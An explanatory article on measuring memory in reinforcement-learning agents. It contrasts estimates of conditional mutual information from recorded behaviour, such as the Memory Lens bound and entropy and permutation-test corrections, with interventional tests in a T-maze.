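# Measuring an agent's memory by passive observation and by intervention

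## What counts as memory, and what it means to watch or to intervene

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. It may be a program in a simulated maze, a robot, or a language model that can read and write files. Animals also fit this description. An agent has memory to the extent that what it observed or did earlier can influence what it does now.

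Researchers measure an agent's memory in two ways. They either record its ordinary behaviour and calculate how much its past helps predict its next action, or they change something, such as its position, inputs or internal variables, and see whether its behaviour changes. The two methods can give different answers about the same agent, partly because "memory" refers to several different properties.

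### The agent and its surroundings

Most of this research treats behaviour as a loop of discrete steps. At each step, the environment (everything outside the agent) produces an observation. The agent then selects an action, which changes the environment before it produces the next observation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, the agent also receives a numerical reward at each step. The *history* is everything the agent has observed and done before the present step. The *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action based on its history and current observation.

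A T-shaped maze illustrates the role of memory. The agent starts at the foot of the T on a tile of either grass or sand, chosen by a fair coin flip. The reward is at the left end of the crossbar if the tile is grass and at the right end if it is sand. The agent sees only the tiles next to it, so it cannot see the starting tile when it reaches the junction. If it still turns the correct way on nearly every run, something has preserved the information about the starting tile until the turn.

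That can happen in two ways. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind technical report, models the loop between agent and world as two linked chains. The agent's memory state depends on its previous memory state and the new observation, and its action depends on that memory state. The state of the world depends on its previous state and the agent's last action, and the next observation depends on the state of the world. Information about the cue can therefore pass inside the agent, from one memory state to the next, or outside it, if an early action leaves a trace in the world that the agent observes later.

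The route an agent takes through its surroundings is a poor guide to what goes on inside it. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon (1981) described an ant walking home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes round a pebble, stops, and moves on. Its path looks irregular and is hard to describe, but Simon attributed the complexity to the beach. A small machine with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round obstacles, might leave a very similar track. He offered this as an empirical hypothesis, which could be tested by checking whether simple rules account for what the ant does.

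*Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) opens its study of agents' memory with Simon's ant. An ant that reacts only to the sand in front of it can still produce a long, intricate path, so a measure of memory has to exclude any behavior that the current observation already explains.

### Four questions about memory

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) lists the meanings that reinforcement-learning researchers have given to "memory". These include an agent's dependence on the past, the capacity of its internal state, particular network designs, and the stores of old experience from which some agents learn. Four questions matter for measurement: whether the past affects the action, how much memory the policy requires, where the information is stored, and what the agent stores but doesn't use.

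*History dependence* is how much the history helps to predict the next action once the current observation is known. Its usual unit is the bit, and its definition rests on entropy. The entropy H of a variable is the average of −log₂ p over its possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome; it measures how uncertain an observer is before seeing the result. *Conditional mutual information*, written I(A; B | C), is the drop in uncertainty about A that comes from learning B when C is already known. Suppose that the corridor of the maze is one tile wide, so that the junction looks the same after either cue, and that the agent always turns correctly. Since a fair coin chose the cue, an observer who sees only the junction faces a fair coin too:

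H(turn | view) = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

I(turn; history | view) = H(turn | view) − H(turn | view, history) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The history gives one bit of information about the turn that the view of the junction does not. Dann and colleagues use this quantity to measure memory use. If it is zero at every step, the action depends only on the most recent observation, and if it is above zero at any step, every implementation of the agent needs some form of memory. If Simon's hypothesis is right, his ant would score close to zero however crooked its path, because the slope and the pebble in front of it account for each move.

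*Memory capacity* is the smallest number of memory states an agent needs to reproduce the policy. Dann and colleagues model memory as a device with K possible states. At every step, a fixed update rule takes the old state and the latest observation, action and reward, and returns a new state. The capacity is the smallest K for which some update rule makes the current observation and the memory state together predict the action as well as the full history does. For the maze it is two, one state for "left" and one for "right". It would still be two if the starting tile came in eight varieties, four meaning left and four meaning right, although the tile would then carry three bits instead of one.

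History dependence and capacity can differ widely. If the fair coin is replaced with one that chooses sand once in a hundred runs, the agent still needs two memory states, because it must still act differently after each cue. But the history dependence at the junction falls to about 0.08 bits, since an observer who always guesses "left" is now nearly always right. An average in bits reflects how often each situation arises as well as what the agent can do, so a policy may need more memory than a low figure suggests. Martin and colleagues use "capacity" differently, to mean a quantity proportional to the number of parameters that an agent can adjust in learning.

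Memory can differ in where the information is held as well as in how much there is. *Internal memory* is information about the past inside the agent, for example in the *hidden state* of a recurrent network, the variables it carries from one step to the next. *External memory* is information about the past in the surroundings, such as a position, a mark or a file, which the agent reads back by observing it. People rely on external memory when they write a shopping list or tie a string around a finger. Martin and colleagues define an "artifact" as an observation that guarantees that a particular other observation occurred earlier. A reader who finds the corner of a page folded down knows that she once saw that page unfolded, even if she has forgotten the page number. In their simulations, agents earned a reward only for reaching a goal, yet they came to use visible paths on the ground. External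 memory can thus arise without a designer planning it.

An older example shows that the boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a choice. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, trained a simulated cart to shuttle between a loading point and an unloading point. The cart cannot see whether it is loaded, so in the middle of the track the right direction depends on where it has been. It solves this problem with one bit, which it sets at one end, clears at the other, and reads along with its other observations. The rule that picks the action uses only the present input and has no memory of its own. The bit is external if the agent is defined as that rule alone, and internal if the agent is defined to include the bit. Simon drew the boundary unusually tightly for human beings, preferring to treat the information in a person's memory as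 part of the environment to which the thinking person adapts. A claim about internal memory therefore needs to specify what counts as the agent.

Agents can also hold information that has little or no effect on what they do. Dann and colleagues studied Deep Q-Networks, game-playing agents that receive the last four screens of an Atari game at every step. Each agent therefore has, in effect, a perfect store of four observations. Although the store was the same size in all 49 games, the agents differed sharply in how much their actions depended on the older screens.

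The demands of a task aren't a reliable guide to an agent's memory use either. In *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025) measured how strongly the outputs of trained policies respond to small changes in earlier observations. One of their tasks was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the current observation contains nearly everything it needs. Even on this one task, how far back a recurrent network responded to observations varied with its design. Performance also fell when the researchers gave the networks only the current observation. They attribute the fall to training, in which a network that always has a history learns to use it, whether or not the task requires one.

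If information doesn't affect the agent's actions in any circumstances, no analysis of behaviour can find it, with or without intervention. An analyst has to examine the agent's internal variables to find it.

### Watching and intervening

A *record* is a log of observations, actions and rewards made while the agent acts without interference. A *passive estimate* is a measurement that an analyst computes from a record alone. An *intervention* sets a variable to a value the analyst chooses, overriding whatever would otherwise have determined it. For example, the analyst might move the agent to another tile, replace what it observes, or overwrite its hidden state.

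The standard notation for an intervention is do(X = x). *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) describes a system as a set of equations, one for each variable, giving its value in terms of its causes and chance. The do operator replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Randomised experiments apply the same idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains, an experimenter who assigns a drug or a placebo at random removes all the ordinary causes of who takes the drug. Any remaining association between the drug and recovery then points to an effect of the drug.

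We can apply this to the maze by widening the corridor so that the agent can walk along either wall. Let F be the floor at the start (grass or sand), P the agent's position halfway along (left or right wall), and T the turn at the end. A coin flip determines F, F and chance determine P, and F, P and chance may all affect T. The expression P(T = r | P = r) is the probability of a right turn given that the agent is at the right wall (the first P stands for probability, the second for position). The expression P(T = r | do(P = r)) is the probability of a right turn given that the analyst has put the agent there.

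Two hypothetical agents behave identically when left alone. Both walk along the left wall after a grass cue and along the right wall after a sand cue. One keeps the cue in its hidden state and turns accordingly. The other has no internal memory and turns towards whichever wall is beside it. The counts below are invented. The first row covers the 100 runs in which the agent walked to the right wall, out of 200 recorded runs split evenly between the cues. The second row covers 100 new runs, also split evenly, in which the analyst moved the agent to the right wall regardless of the cue.

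| Condition | Runs | Right turns: agent with internal memory | Right turns: wall-following agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent walks to the right wall, P = r | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| The analyst puts the agent at the right wall, do(P = r) | 100 | 50 | 98 |

In the record, P(T = r | P = r) is 0.98 for both agents. Under intervention, P(T = r | do(P = r)) is still 0.98 for the wall-follower but 0.50 for the agent with internal memory, which turns right after 49 of the 50 sand cues and 1 of the 50 grass cues. That agent's position never influenced its turn. Its position and turn were correlated in the record because the cue determined both. More observation would not have distinguished the agents, because at the right wall they would act differently only after grass, and neither ever walks there after grass.

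As Pearl states more generally, an analyst cannot tell from a probability distribution alone how it would differ if outside conditions changed. The analyst also needs an experiment, or an assumption about causes that cannot be tested against the record. The two kinds of probability sometimes coincide, and Pearl derives conditions under which they must. In the maze, they would coincide if the agent drifted towards one wall or the other at random, regardless of the cue, because the record would then already contain the comparison that the analyst would otherwise have to create by intervening.

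### Two claims about what watching can achieve

Dann and colleagues hold that an analyst can put a lower bound on an agent's memory from its natural behaviour alone. They estimate from a record of that behaviour how many bits the history contributes to the agent's actions, and prove that this contribution cannot exceed the logarithm of the policy's memory capacity. Déletang and colleagues hold that the difference between keeping a cue internally and off-loading it onto the environment is "undetectable without intervening", and they test for it by pushing an agent to the opposite wall of a wide corridor mid-run.

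The bound concerns how much memory a policy requires, and the test concerns where that memory is, so both claims could be true. But taken literally, the claim of Déletang and colleagues is too strong. In the narrow corridor, the turn still depends on one bit of the agent's history after accounting for its view of the junction. If the record contains everything the agent observes, that bit cannot have reached the turn through the surroundings, so watching is enough to establish internal memory. The wide corridor supports their claim. There, the agent's view at the junction shows which side it arrived on, and this already predicts the turn. The history adds nothing further for either agent, so the passive estimate is zero for both and only the push separates them.

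## Estimating memory from recorded behaviour

Memory Lens, which Dann and colleagues presented at the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in 2016, uses a record of behaviour to estimate the agent's memory of each past step in bits. It treats the agent and its environment as black boxes, so in principle it works for a person or an animal as well as for a program. It assumes that the agent has largely finished learning, so that its policy stays the same throughout the record, and that observations, actions and rewards each take finitely many values.

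### One past step at a time

Let A be the agent's action now and X its current observation. Let Z₁ be everything that happened one step ago (the observation, the action and the reward), Z₂ everything that happened two steps ago, and so on. Memory Lens estimates a series of quantities:

M₀ = I(A; X)

M₁ = I(A; Z₁ | X)

M₂ = I(A; Z₂ | X, Z₁)

M₃ = I(A; Z₃ | X, Z₁, Z₂)

M₀ is the information that the current observation gives about the action, and using it requires no memory. M₁ is the additional information from the previous step, and M₂ is the additional information from the step before that. The terms from M₁ onwards sum to the history dependence, I(A; history | X).

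Dann and colleagues calculate each conditional term from four entropies:

I(A; B | C) = H(A, C) + H(B, C) − H(A, B, C) − H(C)

where H(A, C) is the entropy of A and C taken together. For an example, let every observation be a fair coin flip. The agent ignores the current flip and names the previous one correctly with probability 0.9. Since the current flip has no bearing on the action, M₀ = 0. The only part of Z₁ that matters is the previous flip, F, which can therefore stand in for it:

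M₁ = H(A, X) + H(F, X) − H(A, F, X) − H(X) = 2 + 2 − 2.47 − 1 = 0.53 bits

The 2.47 bits consist of one bit for each of the two flips and 0.47 bits for the agent's unreliability, which is the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Earlier flips don't affect the action, so M₂ and all later terms are zero.

Single terms can mislead even when an analyst knows every probability exactly. Suppose a different agent reports whether the last two flips before the current one matched. Neither flip predicts the report without the other, so M₁ = 0 and M₂ = 1 bit. An analyst who stopped at the first zero would conclude that this agent has no memory. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis (2013), in *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information*, met the same difficulty when estimating the order of a Markov chain, which is the number of preceding symbols on which the next symbol depends.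 They test one lag after another and suggest continuing for a few lags past the first zero as a precaution.

Overlap between past steps can also make the individual terms misleading. If the last two steps carry the same information, M₁ includes all of it and M₂ is zero, even if the agent relies on the older step. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) uses a similar breakdown to measure how much memory an environment demands, but removes the dependence on order by averaging over every order in which the past steps could be added. For Memory Lens, the total is safer to interpret than its parts because it is the same in any order.

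### Entropies from a limited record

The probabilities in the formula must be estimated from counts in the record, most simply by using the observed frequencies. This *plug-in* estimate makes entropies too low on average. For example, four draws from four equally likely outcomes include all four only about 9% of the time. Otherwise, the observed frequencies are less even than the true probabilities, which lowers the estimated entropy.

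Memory Lens uses a correction that the physicist Peter Grassberger derived in *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings* (2003). If a record contains N samples, and value i occurs nᵢ times, the estimate is

H = ln N − (1/N) Σ nᵢ G(nᵢ)

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The plug-in estimate has the same form, with ln nᵢ in place of G(nᵢ). The two functions are close for large counts, and even at a count of 4, G(4) is 1.396 and ln 4 is 1.386. They differ most for values that occur only once, since G(1) is −1.27 and ln 1 is 0. Each such value raises Grassberger's estimate relative to the plug-in estimate, which makes sense because many other values are probably missing from a record full of one-off values.

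Grassberger shows that the corrected estimate is still too low, but by less than 0.141 M/N nats, where M is the number of possible values. This error is negligible if every value has an expected count above about five, and serious if there are far fewer samples than possible values. *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (Grassberger, 2021) describes estimators with adjustable settings that can eliminate the bias. However, finding the best settings requires the exact distribution, and anyone who has that can calculate the entropy directly.

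Analysts who want to implement Memory Lens will need to correct the formula printed in the paper, which leaves out the factor nᵢ. For two values that occur 50 times each, the correct formula gives 0.69 nats (one bit), and the printed one gives 4.5 nats. This is probably a misprint, because Dann and colleagues report that other estimators, including the plug-in, gave very similar results on their data, which would hardly be possible if their code had the same error. They cite *Improved Information Gain Estimates for Decision Tree Induction* (Nowozin, 2012) for the formula, and that paper includes the factor. Nowozin also found the estimator more accurate than the plug-in on simulated data with 40 classes.

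### The lower bound on memory capacity

The main theoretical result of Memory Lens is that, at every step,

M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + … ≤ log₂ (memory capacity)

The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any agent that reproduces the policy with K memory states, and let Y be its memory state just before it acts. The update rule computes Y from the history.
2. By the definition of reproducing a policy, X and Y together predict the action as well as X and the whole history do. The history therefore gives exactly as much information about the action as Y does: I(A; history | X) = I(A; Y | X).
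3. One variable cannot give more information about another than its own entropy, so I(A; Y | X) ≤ H(Y).
4. A variable with K possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ K.

The argument holds for every K large enough to reproduce the policy, including the smallest. For the coin-naming agent, 0.53 ≤ log₂ K means K is at least 1.44. Since K is a whole number, the agent needs at least two memory states, and two are enough to store the last flip.

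The bound assumes that the record includes everything the agent observes, and that no unrecorded influence persists from step to step, such as a difference between two agents whose logs an analyst has combined. It also assumes that the agent needs no memory to keep time, because the update rule in the definition of capacity receives the step number. Under this definition, an agent that goes left on odd steps and right on even steps, whatever it observes, needs no memory, and at any given step its history doesn't help predict its action. But if the analyst pools all steps, the previous action predicts the next one perfectly and M₁ is one bit. A pooled estimate is therefore a bound on the memory of an agent that has to keep time for itself.

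### How loose the bound can be

The sum of M₀, M₁ and the later terms cannot exceed the entropy of one action, however much the agent stores. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so the sum is at most log₂ 18 ≈ 4.17 bits, and the bound can never show that an agent needs more than 18 memory states. If the agent acts at random 5% of the time, choosing uniformly among the 18 actions, the maximum drops to about 3.7 bits.

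The bound can be far below the true capacity. Suppose an agent watches ten fair coin flips, waits for a signal, and then names all ten in order. When the signal comes, the agent needs a different memory state for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. But each action reveals only one flip, so the bound at any step is one bit, or two memory states.

The proof extends to several actions in a row, which removes the ceiling. The analyst fixes a moment and measures, for each later action, how much information the history before that moment gives about the action, given everything that happened in between. All of this information has to pass through the memory state at the fixed moment, so by the chain rule for mutual information, the terms for successive actions sum to at most log₂ K. For the agent that recites ten flips, the sum is ten bits, and the bound is exact. This method needs more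 data, because the analyst has to estimate how the action depends on ever longer stretches of the record.

Dann and colleagues tighten the bound in a different way, by restricting the calculation to chosen events. The theorem still holds if the analyst keeps only the cases that meet some condition, as long as the history and the current observation determine whether it is met. In the T-shaped maze with a narrow corridor, the agent uses its memory only at the junction. If a run takes ten steps, the history dependence is 0.1 bits when the analyst pools all the steps and one bit when the analyst keeps only those at which the agent sees the junction.

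Selection can also compensate for an environment in which one cue is rare. If only one run in a hundred starts on sand, the dependence at the junction is about 0.08 bits. An analyst with 10,000 runs could keep all the sand runs, roughly 100, and about 100 grass runs chosen by a detail of their history that is unrelated to the turn. The two cues are then equally common, and the estimate rises to one bit.

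The condition must not involve the action. If an agent turns at random and the analyst keeps only the runs in which the turn happened to match the cue, the estimate will be a full bit of memory that doesn't exist. Searching through many conditions for the highest estimate also inflates the result, because some conditions will give high estimates by chance. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the condition using one half of the record and calculating the estimate on the other half.

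### When histories rarely recur

Long histories rarely repeat, which is the method's most serious practical problem. If a combination of past steps occurs only once, the record contains only one action for it, so that action looks perfectly predictable.

Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis give an approximate formula for the resulting bias in the plug-in estimate. Their formula is for sequences with a single set of symbols. For variables with different numbers of values, the same reasoning gives an upward bias of about

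c (a − 1)(b − 1) / 2N nats

where a is the number of actions, b the number of values that the added past step can take, c the number of possible contexts (combinations of everything already known), and N the number of samples. Take an agent with four actions and ten possible observations, no rewards, and a record of 10,000 steps. A past step then has 40 possible values. For M₁ there are 10 contexts, and the bias is about 0.08 bits. For M₂ there are 400 contexts, and the formula gives 3.4 bits, although four actions can carry only two. The approximation has broken down by then, since it assumes that every combination occurs often, but it does show that the record is much too short to estimate M₂ in this way.

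In the extreme case, a memoryless agent that acts at random would seem to have a perfect memory of exactly one step. Suppose that each observation recurs often, but never twice with the same preceding step. Every combination of Z₁ and X is then unique, so adding the action creates no new distinctions, and H(Z₁, X) and H(A, Z₁, X) are equal and cancel. That leaves M₁ = H(A, X) − H(X), which is all the uncertainty about the action that remains given the current observation. One step further back, every combination in the formula is unique, so all four entropies are equal and M₂ is zero. Both the plug-in estimator and Grassberger's estimator give this result.

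When there are few distinct symbols, the approach can still detect dependence on symbols many steps back. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis generated two-symbol sequences from randomly chosen Markov chains of known order and compared their estimate with several standard criteria. With sequences of 500 symbols, their method correctly identified an order of seven in 73 of 100 cases, while the widely used Akaike information criterion did so in 2. An order of seven with two symbols gives 128 contexts, each of which occurs about four times on average in such a sequence. An agent with 40 possible values per step would have 1,600 contexts at an order of two.

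### Redrawing the last action

Because the estimates are biased, a value above zero does not establish that an agent uses its memory. Dann and colleagues therefore use a permutation test. They keep every history and current observation as recorded, but replace each final action with one drawn at random according to how often the agent takes each action overall. They do this 100 times, recalculate the estimate each time, and sort the results from lowest to highest. The original estimate counts as significant if it is at least as high as the 95th result.

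The redrawn data have the same size and histories as the real data, so they should show a similar bias. But redrawing actions from their overall frequencies simulates an agent that ignores both its history and its current observation. A test of whether history matters once the current observation is known needs a simulated agent that ignores only its history.

Often this only makes the test too strict. Suppose a memoryless agent always takes the same action in response to a given observation. Its plug-in estimate of M₁ is exactly zero, because there is no uncertainty for the history to reduce. The redrawn actions vary within each observation, so their estimates are above zero. The threshold is therefore too high, and the test may miss weak memory.

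The test can also produce false positives. Suppose a memoryless agent sees a plain corridor on 99,000 of 100,000 steps and always goes forward there. On the other 1,000 steps it sees a fork and flips a fair coin to decide whether to go forward or turn. The corridor has only two possible preceding steps, but each fork follows a step that never recurs, so the history seems to remove a whole bit of uncertainty at the forks. M₁ therefore averages 0.01 bits over the record. The agent turns on only 0.5% of all steps, so redrawn actions at the forks are nearly always "forward" and leave little uncertainty to remove. The estimates from redrawn actions are about 0.0005 bits. The estimate from the original record is twenty times larger, so the test wrongly indicates memory.

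The analyst can fix this by shuffling actions only among steps with the same context, which is the current observation for M₁ and the current observation plus the previous step for M₂. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why this works when the context is discrete. Within each group, the hypothesis is that the two remaining variables are independent, which shuffling can validly test. In the fork example, shuffling among the forks leaves the estimate at 0.01 bits every time, so the real value no longer stands out. The analyst must also count ties against significance, whereas the rule in Memory Lens would count a tie as significant. In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) calculate the share of shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one, and reject the hypothesis only if that share is small.

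These guarantees assume that samples are independent, but consecutive steps of the same game are not, because each action helps determine the next observation and becomes part of the history of later steps. An analyst could restore independence by using one randomly chosen step from each game. This would discard most of the record, but 10,000 recorded games would still provide 10,000 samples.

Matched contexts help only if contexts recur. Kim and colleagues prove that no test can get around this without further assumptions. They consider tests that keep false positives below a chosen rate α for every distribution with discrete contexts. For such a test on n samples, the chance of detecting a real dependence is at most

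α ρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J

where ρ is the probability that J random draws of the context are all different, for any J of at least n(n − 1). Suppose that an analyst has 10,000 samples, and that even ten billion draws of the context would almost certainly contain no repeats. A test with a 5% false-positive rate then detects real dependence at most about 6% of the time, little better than guessing.

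One possible assumption is smoothness, which means that similar contexts lead to similar behaviour. The analyst can then divide the contexts into bins and shuffle within each bin. Narrow bins limit false positives but may contain too few samples to detect an effect. Kim and colleagues show that the bins must get narrower as the sample grows for the test to remain valid, and they propose using fine bins for the shuffling and coarser ones for the statistic. A later paper, *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026), extends the theory to bins chosen from the data and finds that equally sized bins are optimal in a simple linear model. Smoothness is often doubtful for agents, because a policy that picks the highest-scoring action can act differently on two screens that differ by a few pixels.

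Another option is to fit a model that predicts the action from the context alone and draw replacement actions from it. This avoids the need for exact matches, but the test is then only as good as the model. Repeated shuffling also becomes too slow for long sequences, so *Markov chain order estimation with parametric significance tests of conditional mutual information* (Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis, 2015) replaces it with an approximate formula.

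### The Atari study

Dann and colleagues applied Memory Lens to Deep Q-Networks trained on 49 Atari games, for 50 million steps per game. The networks received their four screens as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. They took a random action 5% of the time and otherwise the action with the highest predicted value. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of up to 10,000 steps for each network. Since the policies do not change over time, they pooled all the steps of a game rather than estimating memory use at each one.

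The paper presents M₀ to M₃ for each game in a bar chart that shows only the values that passed its significance test. The text gives no figures for the sharp differences reported between games.

The paper does not explain how the researchers turned the screens into countable symbols. If the symbols were exact images, each with 7,056 pixels, many combinations of consecutive screens may have occurred only once, and M₁ could have included uncertainty that has nothing to do with memory. If they were simplified images, the bound may not hold. Suppose an agent moves its paddle towards the ball on the current screen, and the symbols record only which half of the screen contains the ball. The previous step then helps to locate the ball more precisely, so M₁ is above zero even though the agent uses only the current screen.

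Simplifying only the past steps is safe because it can reduce the total information from the history but never increase it. Problems arise when the analyst's version of the current observation contains less information than the agent's. An analyst who has to simplify should therefore keep the current observation in full, even though this makes matching contexts rarer.

Estimating a further quantity, M₄, could have served as a check. The networks receive only four screens, so once the analyst knows the current screen and the three steps before it, anything from four steps back adds no information about the action. The true value of M₄ is therefore zero, and any estimate above zero would have shown how much bias to expect with that number of contexts. However, each context might have occurred so rarely that the estimate fell to zero for lack of data. The study also made 147 comparisons, three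 lags in each of 49 games, and a test with a 5% error rate would flag about seven of them even if none of the networks used its older screens. The differences between games may well be real, but the study isn't a reliable source for how much memory any one network uses.

### Predicting the action instead of counting

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove a limit on procedures that compute a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the bound is correct with 99% probability for any distribution, and N is at least 50, the procedure almost never returns more than 2 ln N + 5 nats.

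The proof uses the same arithmetic as the birthday paradox. If a distribution has many more than N² rare values, a sample of size N is unlikely to contain any of them twice. The sample then looks like one from a distribution with on the order of N² values, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N. A procedure that is correct for every distribution has to allow for the entropy being this low.

The limit hardly matters for a single action, because with 10,000 samples it is about 34 bits, well above the 4.17 bits that one choice among 18 actions can carry. It becomes important when an analyst adds up information over many actions to detect larger memories. Certifying 100 bits would take at least 9 × 10¹³ samples.

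McAllester and Stratos propose an alternative without the guarantee. Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, so they train one model to predict a variable on its own and another to predict it given a second variable, then compare how well the two models predict. On simulated data with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, their method gave 104.2 nats, while the six other methods they tested gave between 4.9 and 62. When they shuffled pairs of documents so that the true value should have been close to zero, the estimates were about −2.5 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so the method can be wrong by at least that much.

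To estimate how much an agent's actions depend on history, the analyst trains one model to predict the action from the current observation, and another to predict it from the observation and the history. The estimate is the difference in their average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability each model gave to the action taken). This works for images and long histories because the models can generalise across contexts that never repeat exactly. The analyst should evaluate both models on games outside the training data. If the model with the history is poor, the estimate is too low, and at worst the analyst overlooks some memory. If the model without the history is poor, the error is more serious, because the history may then improve prediction only by making up for that model's weakness, and the analyst reports too much memory. Repeating the calculation with histories swapped between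 games would reveal some errors, but not this overestimate.

Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, develop the two-model approach for continuous data, using neural networks called normalizing flows to represent the probability distributions. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) derives an estimator for a measure that is zero exactly when two variables are independent given a third. The estimator is a kernel method, which means it smooths over neighbouring data points. It could help detect memory in an agent with continuous observations, but its values are not conditional mutual information in bits, so the bound on memory capacity does not apply to them.

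For discrete data, *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) compares entropy estimators by how well they recover known values of conditional mutual information. The comparison covers six settings for the number of possible values, with 1,000 randomly generated distributions in each. The same kind of test is useful before any measurement of memory. An analyst can simulate an agent with a known dependence on history in the same environment, generate a record of the planned length, and check whether the chosen method recovers that dependence. In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) study the more basic question of how many samples are needed to distinguish a conditional mutual information of zero from one above a chosen threshold. They also assume independent samples.

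### Later uses of the same quantity

The later paper *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) uses the quantity behind Memory Lens to design memory for robots that carry out long tasks from camera images, rather than to measure finished agents. It defines the information that a robot's memory should contain as I(action; history | observation), where the action is the one an expert would take. The chain rule splits this into the part the memory keeps and the part it discards, which is zero for an ideal memory. The researchers train the memory and the policy together to predict the expert's actions, so they do not have to estimate the quantity directly.

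*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to the environment. It removes everything the current observation can predict about the next one, then checks whether earlier observations help explain the remainder. If they do, the current observation is missing relevant information and an agent might benefit from memory, but the test does not show whether the agent uses any.

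Researchers have measured memory in trained agents using derivatives of the policy with respect to past observations. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) introduces Recall Density, which averages the relative size of these derivatives over many trajectories to show which parts of the past most influence the current decision. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues summarise similar derivatives as a single number of steps, which they call Temporal Range. They describe quantitative measures of how much trained policies use their history as "largely absent", and their reference list does not include Memory Lens. Derivatives avoid the problem of rare contexts, because the analyst can calculate them in any context without waiting for it to recur. But they require access to the network, measure its response to very small changes in its input, and do not give a figure in bits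 or a bound on memory capacity.

They are also not automatically more accurate. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested Temporal Range on tasks in which the agent must repeat the observation from exactly k steps earlier, so the correct range is k. For k = 1, the average error was between 7.4 and 11.3 steps, depending on the type of network. The network with the smallest error, a gated recurrent unit, performed the task almost perfectly but had a measured range of 8.4 steps. At least part of the error comes from the definition, which averages the influence of each observation over all later outputs but measures every distance from the end of the window. For an agent that perfectly repeats the preceding observation throughout a window of 40 steps, the formula gives about 9.2 steps instead of 1.

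## What a record of behaviour cannot settle

A longer record reduces the bias of entropy estimates. Other errors would remain even if an analyst knew the exact probability of every combination of recorded events, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in ordinary circumstances.

### A cue and its trace

Suppose each run begins with a cue F, a fair bit. Later the agent observes a bit X, which differs from F with probability q. In the wide corridor of the maze, for example, F would be the starting tile and X the wall beside the agent. The agent then takes an action A. A *remembering agent* stores F at the start and acts on the stored copy, so A = F. A *reading agent* stores nothing and acts on what it sees, so A = X.

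For the remembering agent, the information that the cue gives about the action, once X is known, is whatever uncertainty X leaves about the cue:

I(A; F | X) = H(F | X) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

This is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For the reading agent the result is always zero, because X alone determines the action.

The analyst can intervene by setting X with a fresh coin flip in every run. X no longer gives any information about F, so H(F | X) is one bit whatever q was. The remembering agent scores one bit and the reading agent still scores zero.

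| q | Remembering agent, from the record | Remembering agent, X randomised | Reading agent, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.016 | 0.12 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

When q = 0, no analysis of the record can tell the two agents apart, as in the wide corridor. When q = 0.016, they act differently in 16 runs out of 1,000, so an unlimited record shows that the remembering agent has memory. This agent acts on its memory in every run, but the estimate is only 0.12 bits because X is nearly always an adequate substitute for F. The estimate for the same agent rises from zero to one bit as its surroundings become less informative, even though nothing inside the agent changes.

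Randomising X can miss memory too. Suppose an agent acts on X whenever it sees X, and uses its stored copy of F only when X is missing. If X is never missing, this agent scores zero both in the record and when the analyst randomises X. It scores one bit only if the analyst hides X. An interventional score therefore also depends on the agent's circumstances, but the analyst chooses them.

### Prediction and influence

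Researchers who study complex systems use general versions of both scores. *Transfer entropy*, which Thomas Schreiber introduced, measures how much the present state of a source helps predict the next state of a destination, once the destination's own last k states are known. An analyst can compute it from a record. *Information flow*, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed, measures how much the destination's next state would depend on the source if the analyst intervened to set the relevant variables.

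As Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation*, point out, both are forms of conditional mutual information, and they differ in the probabilities that go into the calculation. Transfer entropy uses the probabilities in the record. For the flow from F to A with X imposed, the probability of each combination is instead

P(x) × P(f | do(X = x)) × P(a | do(F = f), do(X = x))

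Setting X does not affect the earlier cue, so the middle term is always one half. The flow from F to A is therefore one bit for the remembering agent and zero for the reading agent, the same scores as when X is randomised.

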